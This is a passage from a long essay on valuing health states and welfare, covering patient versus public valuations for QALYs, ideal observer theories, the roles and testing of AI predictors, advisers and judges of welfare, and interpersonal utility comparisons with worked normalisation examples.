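The medicines in the middle row include treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis. NICE warns that the sample is small, and that most of these treatments bring such small gains in QALYs that a modest price cut could offset the change. Lamb fears that some patients will lose access, a concern his members would want NICE to share. In the recalculation, a new sample and a finer questionnaire changed one group's cost per QALY by more than half, even with the same kind of evaluator, so it is hard to treat a value set as a technical detail.

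### Who pays and who knows

In *Whom should we ask*, Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) found 82 articles that took a side on who should value health states. Many of the arguments on one side have a counterpart on the other. For example, a healthy person may think paralysis down one side of the body is about as bad as the same paralysis with loss of speech, while a patient knows how much being able to speak is worth. But a patient who has been ill for decades may understand full health just as poorly. Helgesson and colleagues judge that people with experience of a state are probably the most accurate source, because they know more about it, but do not consider the question settled.

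The most common argument for using the public's evaluations is that taxpayers fund the service and should decide how it spends their money. Helgesson and colleagues reply that who should decide on spending is a different question. By paying for dialysis, the taxpayer from the first example may become entitled to a say in how many machines the hospital buys, but he does not learn what dialysis is like.

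The taxpayer argument also fits poorly with what the interviewers ask. In a time trade-off, they ask the taxpayer to imagine himself in a health state and say how many healthy years he would accept in exchange. They don't ask how much of his tax should go to people in that state, so even if he has a right to an opinion about spending, a value set doesn't record it.

A better argument treats public health care as insurance. People choose their cover before they know which illnesses they will get, so a fair valuation might come from people who do not know their future health and have no stake in any one disease. Philosophers call this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. The American panel that recommended public values in 1996 appealed to this idea, which does give a reason to prevent patients from putting their own illness ahead of others.

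But someone buying insurance chooses worse without knowing how bad each illness would be. The panel itself asked for a sample of "fully informed members of the community", and a short description of a stranger's symptoms can hardly make people fully informed. Gandjour, one of the economists Helgesson and colleagues quote, even uses Harsanyi's version of the veil to defend patients' values. If I might turn out to be any of the patients, I need to know how each of them fares.

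In theory, patients' vested interests could bias how they value their own health states. In practice, patients tend to value those states more highly than the public does, which makes treatments that improve them look less worthwhile. Helgesson and colleagues therefore find the worry unjustified. Their reply works for treatments that relieve symptoms. But a higher value strengthens the case for treatments that prolong life, so there we couldn't tell whether a patient's high value was honest or self-serving.

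Adaptation makes individual reports hard to interpret, and here it also becomes a policy question. Brazier and colleagues distinguish learning new skills or taking up new activities from denying how bad things are or forgetting what full health was like. An agency might reasonably want to count the first kind of change and discount the second, but a patient's single rating combines both. Using these ratings may also be unfair to patients who have worked hard to cope with a disability. They report better lives, which shrinks the measured benefit of curing them, so they may lose funding to patients who made less effort.

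That is a good reason to give such patients extra priority, but a poor reason to record their lives as worse than they are. The same distinction applies to NICE's case for its new value set. NICE says the set depicts society's preferences more accurately, and the evidence supports this. NICE also expects the set to measure the benefits of treatment more accurately, but that follows only if a health benefit is whatever the public would prefer. Someone who thinks the benefit lies in the patient's experience can accept the first claim and doubt the second.

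### Informing the public

Powell and colleagues asked thirty members of the British public, all adults, in six groups of five, to imagine spending ten years in each of two health states, one with moderately severe physical problems and the other with moderately severe mental ones. The researchers then showed them how patients' accounts differed from other people's guesses. Most participants had found the states hard to imagine, and many were surprised that funding decisions relied on such guesses. One compared this practice to asking people who had never driven a Porsche how it handles.

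The thirty participants generally thought patients' answers were more accurate, though they also mentioned that patients have a stake in the outcome. Thirty people are too few to represent a country, and these thirty had just watched a presentation about the public's mistakes. Still, people who learn about the practice of using public values tend to dislike it, which is awkward for an agency that adopts it out of respect for the public.

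The participants favoured informing the public without steering it. Brazier and colleagues also find this compromise the most promising. The general public remains the evaluator, but people learn what a state is like before they value it. A review published in 2009 found 14 studies that had tried this, using recordings, videos, simulated symptoms or exercises about adaptation. In a study by McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues, people listened to patients with rheumatoid arthritis explain how they had adapted, and then raised their values for three states of the disease.

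Discussion alone may change people's values less. Stein and colleagues had a panel of 15 members of the public value 41 health states over six months, and let them discuss the states and revise their answers. Discussion did not significantly change the values, although the members said it reassured them. The panel had heard nothing from patients, and with so few people the study could easily have missed a small effect.

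It is hard to tell when such a public has become well informed. Researchers mostly look at whether its values have moved closer to patients' values, but if that is the test, they could use the patients' values directly. Informing the public is worthwhile only if informed people sometimes have good reason to stop short of the patients' values, for example because they believe that patients have forgotten what they lost. An organiser who chooses cheerful recordings could also bias the result, making a treatment seem less valuable if it relieves symptoms and more valuable if it prolongs life. And no one has shown how to inform people in this way about thousands of EQ-5D states, when the same difficulty with washing and dressing may come from a stroke or from Parkinson's disease.

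### What counts as society

A British value set represents society only in a limited sense, because it is built from the private answers of a sample of people who each imagine being ill themselves. Helgesson and colleagues consider these values no more social than those of a group of patients. An average can also hide disagreement about what words mean. In one of Powell's groups, one participant took "moderately anxious" to mean very anxious, and another took it to mean not that anxious. If half the sample values a state at 0.9 and the other half at 0.3, the value set may list it at 0.6, which matches nobody's view. Whether the mean is the right way to combine such answers is part of the general problem of choosing an aggregation rule.

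A citizens' jury is society evaluating in a fuller sense, because a small group hears experts, argues and tries to agree on a recommendation. It can take up questions that time trade-off leaves out, such as whether a health service should favour the young or the very ill. But it usually produces advice and no numbers, which is a weakness for this purpose. Brazier and colleagues suggest having jurors answer the same time trade-off questions before and after they deliberate, which would at least show how much the arguments changed their answers.

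Appointed experts already make many of the remaining decisions. NICE multiplies the QALYs from some treatments for severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7, using cut-offs it sets itself. In Sweden, TLV's general guidelines on subsidising and pricing medicines (*Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel*) allow a higher cost for the same health gain when the condition is more severe. Both agencies thus keep a moral judgement about priority separate from the value of each health state.

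Given this separation, the work could be divided: people who know a health state could supply its value, an informed public could debate which patients deserve priority, and a committee could apply the result and be accountable for it. One of Powell's participants instead proposed a weighted average, with half the weight for the public and a quarter each for patients and carers. This is easy to calculate, but it mixes knowledge of an illness with opinions about funding, and nobody can tell afterwards which of the two decided the case. Dividing the work would keep them separate, but researchers would first need better values from severely ill people, whom the Swedish surveys mostly missed.

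## An ideal or artificial evaluator

Patients know what their illness is like but have a stake in how the health service values it, while the public has less of a stake but knows much less. Philosophers have long imagined an evaluator who knows how everyone fares and favours nobody. No real person fits that description, but a computer program that has learned from many people's reports might do part of the job. It would need to be much more trustworthy to decide whether a patient gets dialysis than to predict that she will feel wretched afterwards.

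### Smith's impartial spectator

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith started with how we judge other people's feelings in everyday life. We imagine being in someone's situation and compare what we feel with what he seems to feel. If the two match, we approve of his feelings. If he rages over an insult that barely stirs us, we disapprove.

So far this is only psychology, since onlookers can approve of the wrong things. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* describes how Smith gets from this psychology to a moral standard. Other people judge us as we judge them, so we learn to see ourselves through their eyes. Then we discover that real onlookers may be misinformed or have something to gain. Because we want to deserve praise as well as receive it, we imagine an onlooker who knows the facts and has no connection with anyone involved, and ask what that person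 would approve of. Smith called this imagined onlooker the impartial spectator.

Early in the book, Smith takes putting myself in your place to mean imagining how I would feel there, but near the end he says it means imagining how you feel there. The taxpayer who gave dialysis a 3 had imagined himself on the machine and shuddered. Under Smith's later version, he would imagine being a woman who has had three sessions a week for years, with her habits and her friends on the ward. This is much harder, but only this version is about her experience.

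A spectator modeled on the people around us may share their prejudices. In a society of slaveholders, "everyone concerned" can come to mean only the slaveholders. In Ben-Moshe's solution, people first correct for ignorance and self-interest by their own society's standards, then drop any limit on whose interests count. This still leaves room for local custom. Smith noted that the same degree of thrift would look miserly in a Polish nobleman and extravagant in a citizen of Amsterdam.

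On Ben-Moshe's reading, the spectator compares people's interests without adding them into one sum. If the council consulted him about plans A, B and C, he might say that Ben and Chloe should accept a small loss for Ana's sake, but he would not give the council a total.

### Firth's observer and Hare's archangel

Almost two centuries later, Roderick Firth turned the spectator into a definition. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), he argued that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. His observer meets six conditions:

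- omniscient about non-moral facts
- omnipercipient, or able to imagine all those facts vividly, including what people feel
- disinterested, with no stake in the outcome
- dispassionate, with no love or jealousy towards particular people that would tilt the judgement
- consistent
- normal in every other respect

Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because the definition would otherwise be circular. The last condition fits poorly with the others, since normal people forget things and have favourites. Firth said that any plausible account of the observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects that such a being is too remote from human feeling for us to know its reactions, or to care about them if we did.

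R. M. Hare's version, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), is an archangel with superhuman knowledge and no partiality. The archangel knows what every outcome is like for everyone it affects, so it could tell the council whether Ana's 9 is a better day than Ben's 6. John Harsanyi describes a similar evaluator, an impartial observer who might turn out to be any of the people affected.

### What the observer is for

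For Firth, the ideal observer's approval makes an act right. David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) argues against this kind of theory with the example of a watch. We have reason to charge its battery because the time does not depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show the correct time. If the watch's reading made it three o'clock, we would not have that reason. Enoch concludes that anyone who thinks our desires create value has no good reason to prefer the desires we would have if we were better informed.

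Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that there is an independent fact to get right, namely what living through an option would be like. People who test ice cream cleanse their palates and change the order of the flavours to learn how each one really tastes. They don't need to believe in a further fact about which flavour they ought to like. The chooser needs what Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast", emotional as well as intellectual. Sobel argues that without one, a person wants the option as she falsely imagines it.

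Enoch's challenge is easier to answer when the evaluator judges experience. If the value of Ana's day to her lies in how it feels, an observer who approves of a day she found miserable is wrong about her welfare. In that case the observer, like a watch, tracks something that doesn't depend on it, so it makes sense to keep improving its accuracy. Firth's stronger claim matters only for the later question of which plan is right, given how all three residents fare.

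Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, argues that we can know an ideal observer's reactions without sharing its point of view, just as we can predict a bat's behaviour without echolocation. We can be fairly sure that the observer would condemn torture, and we can learn from admirable people such as Dorothy Day, who founded a house for the homeless in New York during the Depression. Nobody has given a reason to expect that an omniscient being would judge a white lie by the weather on a distant planet, though it is conceivable. Kawall adds that we only need to be reliable, since hardly any philosopher still thinks knowledge requires certainty.

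The bat analogy is the weak point, because a zoologist can release a bat and see whether it flies where she predicted, but nobody can put a case to an ideal observer and check the answer against a prediction. The best substitute is agreement among well-informed and decent people. That is good evidence about torture but poor evidence about plans A, B and C, on which such people could easily disagree.

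### Whether one mind can know every life

Several philosophers have proposed full information accounts of the good, in which each person has an ideal adviser, a fully informed version of herself whose preferences settle what is good for her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains that reading about two films isn't enough to choose between them, because you also need to know what effect each would have on you, and only someone who has seen them knows that. A fully informed adviser would therefore have to experience every life open to the person, and be able to understand and reason about them all.

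David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no adviser could do this. If she lives the lives one after another and remembers them, the earlier ones change how she experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has already had many kisses cannot find out what another possible first kiss would have been like for a person who had never had one. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she experiences it properly, but she judges it knowing only that life. If she then gets all the memories back at the end, her verdicts may contradict one another, and she has no obvious way to choose between them.

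Living all the lives at once is no better because, as Shemmer summarises the objection, experiencing an event from one point of view excludes experiencing it from a conflicting one. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, has in mind choices such as that between a religious and a secular life, where each option would make the chooser a different person. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, contrasts these with choosing an ice cream, since your tastes would be the same after eating liquorice as after eating peach. But a life of close attention to other people develops sensibilities that a life of deliberate obtuseness destroys. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own left to prefer either.

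Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. He also points out that the objection applies only if "full information" means everything there is to know. An adviser who knows as much as the person is capable of knowing may be good enough. Another reply is that rough comparisons are often enough. A day with a good novel is better than a day with a kidney stone, even if nobody can rank every possible day.

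Someone who adds up experiences has a better reply to Sobel and Rosati, who were attacking theories on which the adviser's preference determines which life is better. Such an adviser needs a stable personality. On the 1997 theory of Kahneman and colleagues, the evaluator needs only a record of how each moment feels to the person living it. The evaluator can use a sixteen-year-old's report on the evening of her first kiss without being sixteen. Even an evaluator with no tastes could in principle add up both lives. But the evaluator would still have to know whether a 7 from a nun and a 7 from the trader she might have become stand for equally good moments, which is as hard as comparing two different people.

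Rosati's other objection is that an ideal adviser may lack authority, because even if she exists, the person she advises may not care what she wants. The adviser needs empathy to understand how much tactless remarks hurt, and a person who lacks empathy may be unmoved by her advice. Norlin compares this person to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* answers part of this objection by counting a person's ideals among her motives. A tactless man may already want to be kinder, in which case the empathetic adviser's advice is relevant to something he cares about.

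Peter Railton tried to avoid the problem by asking what a person's informed self would want their actual self to want. Shemmer shows that the informed self, as adviser, would have to adjust her own desires to the other person's circumstances, and the theory does not say how. An adviser with a fine palate may want expensive wine for herself but not for someone who can't taste the difference. If she wanted leisure for herself and hard labour for him, however, we would suspect ill will rather than insight. Requiring her to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means promoting the other person's well-being, which is what the theory set out to define. Whoever builds an artificial adviser faces the same problem, because no amount of information settles whose good it should pursue or what that good consists of.

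### Predictor, adviser or judge

An artificial system could have three different jobs. A predictor estimates how people feel or will feel. An adviser gives recommendations and reasons to a human evaluator, who then decides. A judge gives a verdict that takes effect, as the hospital's software would if it set the order of the waiting list.

Only accuracy can justify using a predictor, and the hospital has to know what it predicts. If the hospital's old records contain ratings that patients gave days after their sessions, the program that gave the dialysis patient a 5 has learned to predict remembered utility. Its predictions will probably follow the peak-end rule, so if the hospital uses it to choose between a shorter session and a longer one with a gentler ending, it may recommend the longer session, which involves more discomfort. To predict instant utility, the program needs to learn from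 ratings like those the nurse collected every fifteen minutes.

A predictor that makes mistakes can still be useful, because new patients and taxpayers also forecast badly. A program trained on data from thousands of other patients could easily forecast better than either group, and it would need no knowledge of ethics to do so.

An adviser must not only predict accurately but also help the human evaluator decide better, and she must be able to see why it recommends what it does. Shemmer proposes a minimal condition for an ideal adviser that also suits an artificial one. The adviser should give only advice that it could in principle justify to the recipient, or at least to someone the recipient has good reason to trust. Advice that fails this condition "becomes an imposition". A kidney patient may not follow the statistics behind a recommendation, but her doctor or an independent statistician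 should be able to. If the only reason available is that the program has usually been right, the patient has reason to take the recommendation seriously, as she would a prediction, but she can't tell whether it takes into account what matters to her.

A judge also needs the authority to decide. Even if a program had perfectly predicted the feelings of the patient who refused the gentler machine, it would not have been entitled to overrule her. When a decision affects many people, a hospital or a council has to make it for them, and they can ask who authorised it and how to appeal. Those questions matter just as much when software makes the decision as when a committee does. Even someone who accepts Firth's definition of rightness should agree, because what an ideal observer would approve of may be right without anyone being entitled to impose it.

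### Whether an evaluator has to feel

A common argument is that a system without experience cannot evaluate experience at all. William Stewart (2024) makes an unusually strong version of it in *The human biological advantage over AI*, published in *AI & Society* in 2025. He argues that we know murder is wrong because of how we feel when we think about what the victim went through, and that assigning murder a negative number could not give us that knowledge. Such feelings involve the whole body. In fear, the heart speeds up and blood moves to the muscles, and a central nervous system connects these changes with the mind. Stewart believes that such a system has to be grown and that nobody can manufacture or simulate one. He concludes that no AI system could develop a sound ethics, even if it became conscious.

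He compares AI systems to psychopaths, who can imitate empathy well enough to win people's trust and then exploit them without regret. He thinks an artificial system's concern would be just as hollow and could vanish "in a single processing cycle" if a calculation came out differently.

Some of this is right, at least on an experience-based view. If nobody had ever felt anything, an experience-based ethics would have nothing to evaluate. Feeling also affects motivation. A program that receives ratings is like Paul Brand's leprosy patients with their pressure sensors. It gets information about suffering, but has no reason to act on that information unless someone has built it to respond.

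Stewart's argument conflates knowing what pain is like, predicting what people will report about it, and having the authority to rule on it. Knowing what pain is like may well require having felt some, but predicting reports of pain doesn't. Stewart himself expects AI systems to learn to spot the small signs that a friend who says she is fine is really in turmoil. If they can do that, they can do much of a predictor's job. Their accuracy as predictors does not depend on whether they have experiences of their own.

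Human evaluators also rely on testimony. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone knows from her patients that it hurts more than a blood test. Having felt other pains helps her understand the word "pain", but she needs her patients' reports to know how kidney stones compare, and a program can use those reports too. If evaluating an experience required having had it, no doctor or official could compare a hip replacement with dialysis without having been through both.

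Having felt pain doesn't give anyone the authority to make decisions about other people's lives. A man who has suffered may know more about suffering than the committee that allocates dialysis machines, but that does not entitle him to allocate them. Having a nervous system is also not a reason to put humans in particular in charge, as Stewart thinks they should be, since dogs have one too. He also credits language and civilisation, which are a different kind of qualification.

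His worry about stability is better founded, though it doesn't depend on biology. A company can change a program overnight, so a good record in March is weak evidence about the version a hospital installs in June. People change their minds too, but seldom suddenly and in every hospital at the same time.

An evaluator who can feel may notice what testimony leaves out. A nurse who asks only about pain may notice that her patient is also afraid, because she has been afraid herself, and add a question. A program trained only on pain ratings could predict them perfectly without any sign that something is missing. Experience is therefore most useful when deciding what to ask. It also helps with experiences that nobody has yet reported, such as the side effects of a new drug, because a person can at least guess from something similar in her own life.

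### Learning from people's moral choices

Researchers have also tried to build systems that judge actions directly, without first predicting anyone's feelings. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) surveys the early attempts, which learned from very different evaluators. GenEth inferred a general principle from the judgements of ethicists, who scored the harms and benefits in each case with whole numbers and said which action was better. MoralDM combined fixed rules, such as a ban on attempted murder whatever the results, with comparisons to cases that people had already settled. Wu and Lin's program learned from records of human behaviour, on the assumption that most of what people do is ethical.

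The largest source of judgements was the Moral Machine, an MIT website that showed people accidents involving a self-driving car and asked which outcome they preferred. By the time of the survey, about 3 million people had answered, and they generally wanted the car to sacrifice someone if that saved more lives. Noothigattu and colleagues used the answers to model each voter's preferences, then merged the models into one that could be used to decide new cases.

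The Moral Machine's participants judged what should happen to other people, mostly strangers shown in a diagram. Their answers are moral judgements and contain no information about what anyone in the accident felt. A system that learns from them predicts what onlookers will say, which may be useful to a politician but is of little use to an experience-based evaluator. Onlookers' answers also depend on where they imagine themselves. Yu and colleagues report that people are more likely to want a car to sacrifice a passenger to save a greater number of pedestrians when the car is someone else's. They add that people often don't act on the preferences they state.

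A system could match such judgements almost perfectly and still have no moral authority, because it would reproduce any errors in them. In Ben-Moshe's slaveholding society, a program that learned from the respectable citizens would agree with them about nearly everything, including slavery, and Wu and Lin's assumption that most behaviour is ethical would be false where it mattered, in the treatment of slaves. A high rate of agreement shows only that the system predicts judgements well, so someone has to argue on other grounds that the judgements are good, for example by checking what the slaves would say.

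Approval is even weaker evidence. If readers compare a program's advice with a human ethicist's, without knowing which is which, and rate the program's advice as wiser, they may be responding to its patient tone or clear prose. The advice may also suit the readers at the expense of someone who wasn't asked, such as an elderly mother whose children want to know how often they must visit. Smith's distinction between receiving praise and deserving it applies here. High ratings would show that people are ready to take the program's advice, which makes it more urgent to find out whether the advice is good.

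### Tests for each job

Before using a predictor, the hospital should compare its predictions with ratings from patients whose records were not used to train it, collected during treatment where possible. It should check the size of the errors as well as the correlation, separately for each group of patients. If a program is exactly right about 95 patients and four points too high for five who are bedridden, its average error is only 0.2 points, but it is useless for the people who may need help most. The predictor should also be more accurate than simple alternatives, such as a doctor's guess or last year's average. The hospital should repeat these checks whenever the supplier changes the program or the hospital introduces a new treatment.

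An adviser should give the same recommendation when someone rewords the question. If it answers no to both "Should the hospital stop this treatment?" and "Should the hospital continue this treatment?", its advice depends on the wording. Another useful test is to describe the same outcome once as the result of acting and once as the result of doing nothing. On a purely experience-based view, the difference should not matter unless it changes how someone feels. Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and the advice of a system that has learned from them may reflect the same view. The hospital may want to keep that view in the system, but it should know that the view affects the advice.

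The best test of advice is whether people decide better with it. The hospital could randomly assign similar decisions to doctors with and without the program, then ask the patients how they fared. The trial should include some deliberately wrong recommendations. If doctors accept those as readily as the rest, they have stopped evaluating, and the program has replaced them as the evaluator, though no one decided that it should.

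A judge must do more than pass these tests. The people subject to its verdicts, or a body that answers to them, should have chosen the rule it uses to combine their interests, and the rule should be written down where they can read it. A patient whom the program moves down the waiting list should be able to appeal to a person with the power and the time to overrule it. The hospital should also start with decisions it can reverse, such as moving an appointment by a week, rather than decisions such as withdrawing dialysis.

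## Putting different people's experiences on one scale

No matter how good the evaluator is, the council has to find out whether Ana's 9 under plan A means a better day than Ben's 6 under plan B, or whether she just rates more generously. The ratings are consistent with both explanations, so the council needs some further reason to treat her points and his as amounts of the same thing.

Claims about who is better off, or who gains more, are interpersonal comparisons. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, distinguish comparisons of levels from comparisons of units. Their companion paper illustrates a comparison of levels with the claim that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. Its example of a comparison of units is that the gap in well-being between those two was wider than the gap between a child who gets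 an extra scoop of ice cream and one who does not.

To add up the ratings, the council only needs to know how the units of different people's ratings compare. Moving from A to B takes 7 points from Ana and gives 2 each to Ben and Chloe. If Ben's and Chloe's points are worth the same, the total favours A when one of Ana's points is worth more than 4/7 (about 0.57) of one of theirs, and B when it is worth less. C never comes first. So the council doesn't need to know exactly how much Ana's points are worth relative to her neighbours', only whether the ratio is above or below 4/7.

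### Robbins's doubt

The economist Lionel Robbins thought that science could not compare different people's capacities for happiness. In 1938 he retold a story about an Indian official who tried to explain Bentham's ideas to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that they could not be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathise with the Brahmin, but he could think of no observation that would prove him wrong, since no one can look inside another person's mind. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of happiness is a moral assumption, and that economists who make it should say so.

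Many economists then tried to do without comparisons between people. They can still say that one plan is better than another if somebody gains and nobody loses, but none of the council's three plans is better than another by that test. They can also ask whether the winners could compensate the losers in money and still come out ahead. Greaves and Lederman object that this brings comparisons back in by treating an extra dollar as worth the same to everyone, however rich they are.

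Defenders of comparing different people's experiences start from the premise that some of these comparisons are true. A man who gives $5 to a charity that buys mosquito nets loses far less than a child can expect to gain from sleeping under one, and he gives because he believes this. A nurse who sees a patient with a crushed hand before a patient with a rash relies on the same kind of judgement.

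Robbins could answer that the Brahmin was confident too, but the Brahmin's claim is more open to evidence than Robbins supposed. The Brahmin and the man he compared himself with have the same kind of nervous system and both pull their hands away from fire, and nothing in the behaviour of either suggests that one feels ten times as much as the other. Concluding that neither does is an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning by which people conclude that others have feelings at all. Someone who accepts this reasoning about whether other people feel pain can hardly reject it altogether about how much they feel. But it gives only a rough answer, and can rule out a factor of ten between two healthy adults much more easily than a factor of 1.5.

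### What a sum and a minimum require

The economist Amartya Sen and those who followed him in the 1970s worked out how much comparison between people each way of combining utilities requires. They asked how someone could rewrite the numbers without losing information. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, give different numbers for the same temperatures, so a conclusion that holds in only one of them depends on the choice of scale. In the table, *u* is a person's utility, *a* is any number and *b* is any positive number.

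| Information in the numbers | Permitted rewriting | Is a sum meaningful? | Is a minimum meaningful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | Any order-preserving change, different for each person | No | No |
| Cardinal, no comparison | *a* + *bu*, with a different *a* and *b* for each person | No | No |
| Comparable units | *a* + *bu*, with a different *a* for each person but the same *b* | Yes | No |
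| Comparable levels | Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | No | Yes |
| Full comparability | *a* + *bu*, with the same *a* and *b* for everyone | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the residents' ratings have comparable units but not comparable levels. The council can then add 4 to all of Ana's ratings, because only the differences between her ratings are meaningful. This raises every plan's total by 4, so A still has the highest total. But the lowest rating is now 4 under A, 6 under B and 5 under C, so a council that wants to protect the worst-off resident would switch from C to B, even though it has learned nothing new about the residents.

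If only levels are comparable, the council may replace every 9 with 6.5, as long as it also lowers the 7s and 8s to below 6.5 and keeps all the ratings in the same order. The lowest rating under each plan does not change. The totals become 14.5 for A, 14 for B and 15 for C, so C wins.

In practice, knowledge often falls between these classes. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) models it as an incomplete ranking, in which only some pairs of people can be compared. If the council is sure that one of Ana's points is worth between 0.7 and 1.5 of Ben's, A has the highest total throughout the range, so the imprecision does not affect the result. If the range runs from 0.4 to 1.5, the council does not know which total is highest and should say so.

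### Three readings of the same ratings

The council could add the ratings as they are, or it could normalise them first, which means rescaling each person's numbers by a fixed rule. Range normalisation gives each resident's worst plan 0 and best plan 1. Ana's 5 for plan C is three sevenths of the way from her lowest rating, 2, to her highest, 9, so it becomes 0.43. Variance normalisation subtracts each resident's average from their ratings and divides by the ratings' standard deviation, so that everyone's numbers are equally spread out.

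| Method | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Value of one of Ana's points in Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | **17** | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Range normalisation | 1 | **2** | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Variance normalisation | −1.17 | **1.29** | −0.12 | 0.28 |

The last column explains the disagreement. If the ratings are taken at face value, one of Ana's points counts the same as one of Ben's. Both kinds of normalisation count one of Ana's points as less than a third of one of Ben's, well below the 0.57 at which the verdict changes. This is because her ratings range over 7 points and his over only 2, and both methods attribute that whole difference to how Ana and Ben fill in forms.

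In this case that is probably wrong. Ana is housebound and Ben is out all day, so the street probably makes a bigger difference to her. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, object more generally that standardising each person's answers mixes up differences in how people use a scale with real differences in what they are reporting. Normalisation would be accurate if Ana and Ben had equally much at stake, but a council that already believed this would not need to ask them.

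A better defence of normalisation is that it gives every resident about the same influence over the result and limits what anyone can gain by exaggerating. If Ana learned that the council was adding raw scores, she could give A a 10 and the other plans 0. A council might reasonably care about both, but it would then be running something close to an election rather than measuring happiness, so it should not announce that B produces the most happiness.

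Normalisation also makes the verdict depend on which plans people are asked to rate. Suppose the council adds plan D, an all-night lorry depot that nobody wants, which Ana rates at 2 and Ben and Chloe at 0. Ben's ratings now run from 0 to 6, so the normalised difference between his 4 and his 6 shrinks from 1 to 0.33. The range-normalised totals become 2.33 for A, 2.10 for C and 2 for B. Plan A now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. A also becomes the winner under variance normalisation.

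We can avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale independently of the options being compared. QALYs do this by using being dead and full health as the two fixed points for everybody, so the QALY is also a normalised measure. It counts a year of full health as worth the same to whoever lives it, whether or not that person enjoys life. Many people find this fair, but it is surely false of some pairs of people if taken as a claim about their experience.

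### Counting noticeable differences

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit that does not depend on anyone's marking habits. It is the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, which he treated as equal for everyone. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng revived the idea in the 1970s. To compare Ana's loss with Ben's gain, an evaluator would count the just-noticeable steps between each person's days under A and under B. If Ana's days are 20 steps apart and those of her two neighbours are 8 steps apart each, A wins by 20 to 16. If the neighbours' days are 12 steps apart each, B wins by 24 to 20.

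The idea suits an ethics of experience, because a difference that nobody can feel doesn't change how anybody feels. That shows that the smallest noticeable step is the smallest one that counts, but not that it is the same size in two people. A piano tuner hears differences in pitch that most of the audience misses, but we don't conclude that an octave is larger for her. Similarly, a person who makes fine distinctions among her moods might just be more observant than a neighbour whose feelings are as strong, yet the method would give her more weight. The method is also hard to carry out. A psychologist can give someone two electric shocks a few seconds apart and ask which was worse, but can't do that with two months on a street.

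### Harsanyi's impartial observer

John Harsanyi's work, from the 1950s onwards, is the best-known attempt to derive comparisons from preferences. His impartial observer has an equal chance of being each of the people affected. She would see plan A as a gamble with a one-in-three chance of being Ana on a day rated 9 and a two-in-three chance of being a neighbour on a day rated 4. If she follows the standard theory of rational choice under risk, she picks the plan with the highest average utility, which is also the plan with the highest total when the number of people is fixed.

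To do so, she must already have compared being Ana under A with being Ben under B. Harsanyi used what economists now call extended preferences, which are preferences between combinations of a person and that person's situation. He described her imagining herself in Ana's position with Ana's tastes, upbringing and values, then in Ben's position with his, and asking which she would prefer.

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, identifies two further premises that Harsanyi needs. One is that the observer's attitude to gambles reveals how much better one life is than another. If she is indifferent between being Ben under C for certain and a coin toss between being Ana under her best plan and being Ana under her worst, then the value of Ben's life under C must be halfway between the values of Ana's two lives. But a cautious observer might want better odds before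 risking the worse life, so her choices would reflect her caution as well as the differences in value.

The other premise is that all observers would have the same extended preferences. Without it, each observer would have their own set of comparisons. Harsanyi argued that people's tastes differ only because different causes have shaped them. He thought that if the description of each life included all those causes, observers would have nothing left to disagree about.

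*A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (Broome, 1993) shows that people can disagree about which of two lives they prefer even when the descriptions of those lives include the causes of each person's values. Broome would rather be an academic, with an academic's values and pay, than a financial adviser, with a financial adviser's values and pay. He expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite. Broome's career made him value knowledge, and he still values it when he considers a life in which he would not.

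He illustrates the error with a person whose taste for comfort (*c*) over excitement (*e*) grows with age (*t*):

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

For someone with more comfort than excitement, U rises with *t*. It is tempting to infer that this person likes getting older. But dividing the formula by t/100 gives another that represents exactly the same preferences between comfort and excitement at every age:

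V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

If *e* is greater than 1, V falls as *t* rises. Neither formula shows whether the person likes ageing, because age is a cause of the preferences, not something they are about. Harsanyi's universal formula has the same defect. It correctly describes how each person's circumstances produce that person's preferences, but it cannot be used to rank one person's life against another's.

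Broome has no doubt that interpersonal comparisons are possible. In *Extended preferences* (1998), he argues that ordinalism, the view that information about well-being can come only from preferences, is false because it can't accommodate them. He also suspects that people who expect observers to agree assume that a good life consists of a single thing, such as happiness, which each life contains in a definite quantity. He rejects that assumption, but hedonists make it explicitly. For a hedonist, it is a fact that either the academic or the financial adviser has the more pleasant life, or that their lives are equally pleasant. An observer who prefers a less pleasant life has either misjudged how pleasant the lives are or wants something other than pleasure. On this view, an observer's preference can be evidence that one life is better than another, but it can't make that life better.

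### Whether extended preferences can be repaired

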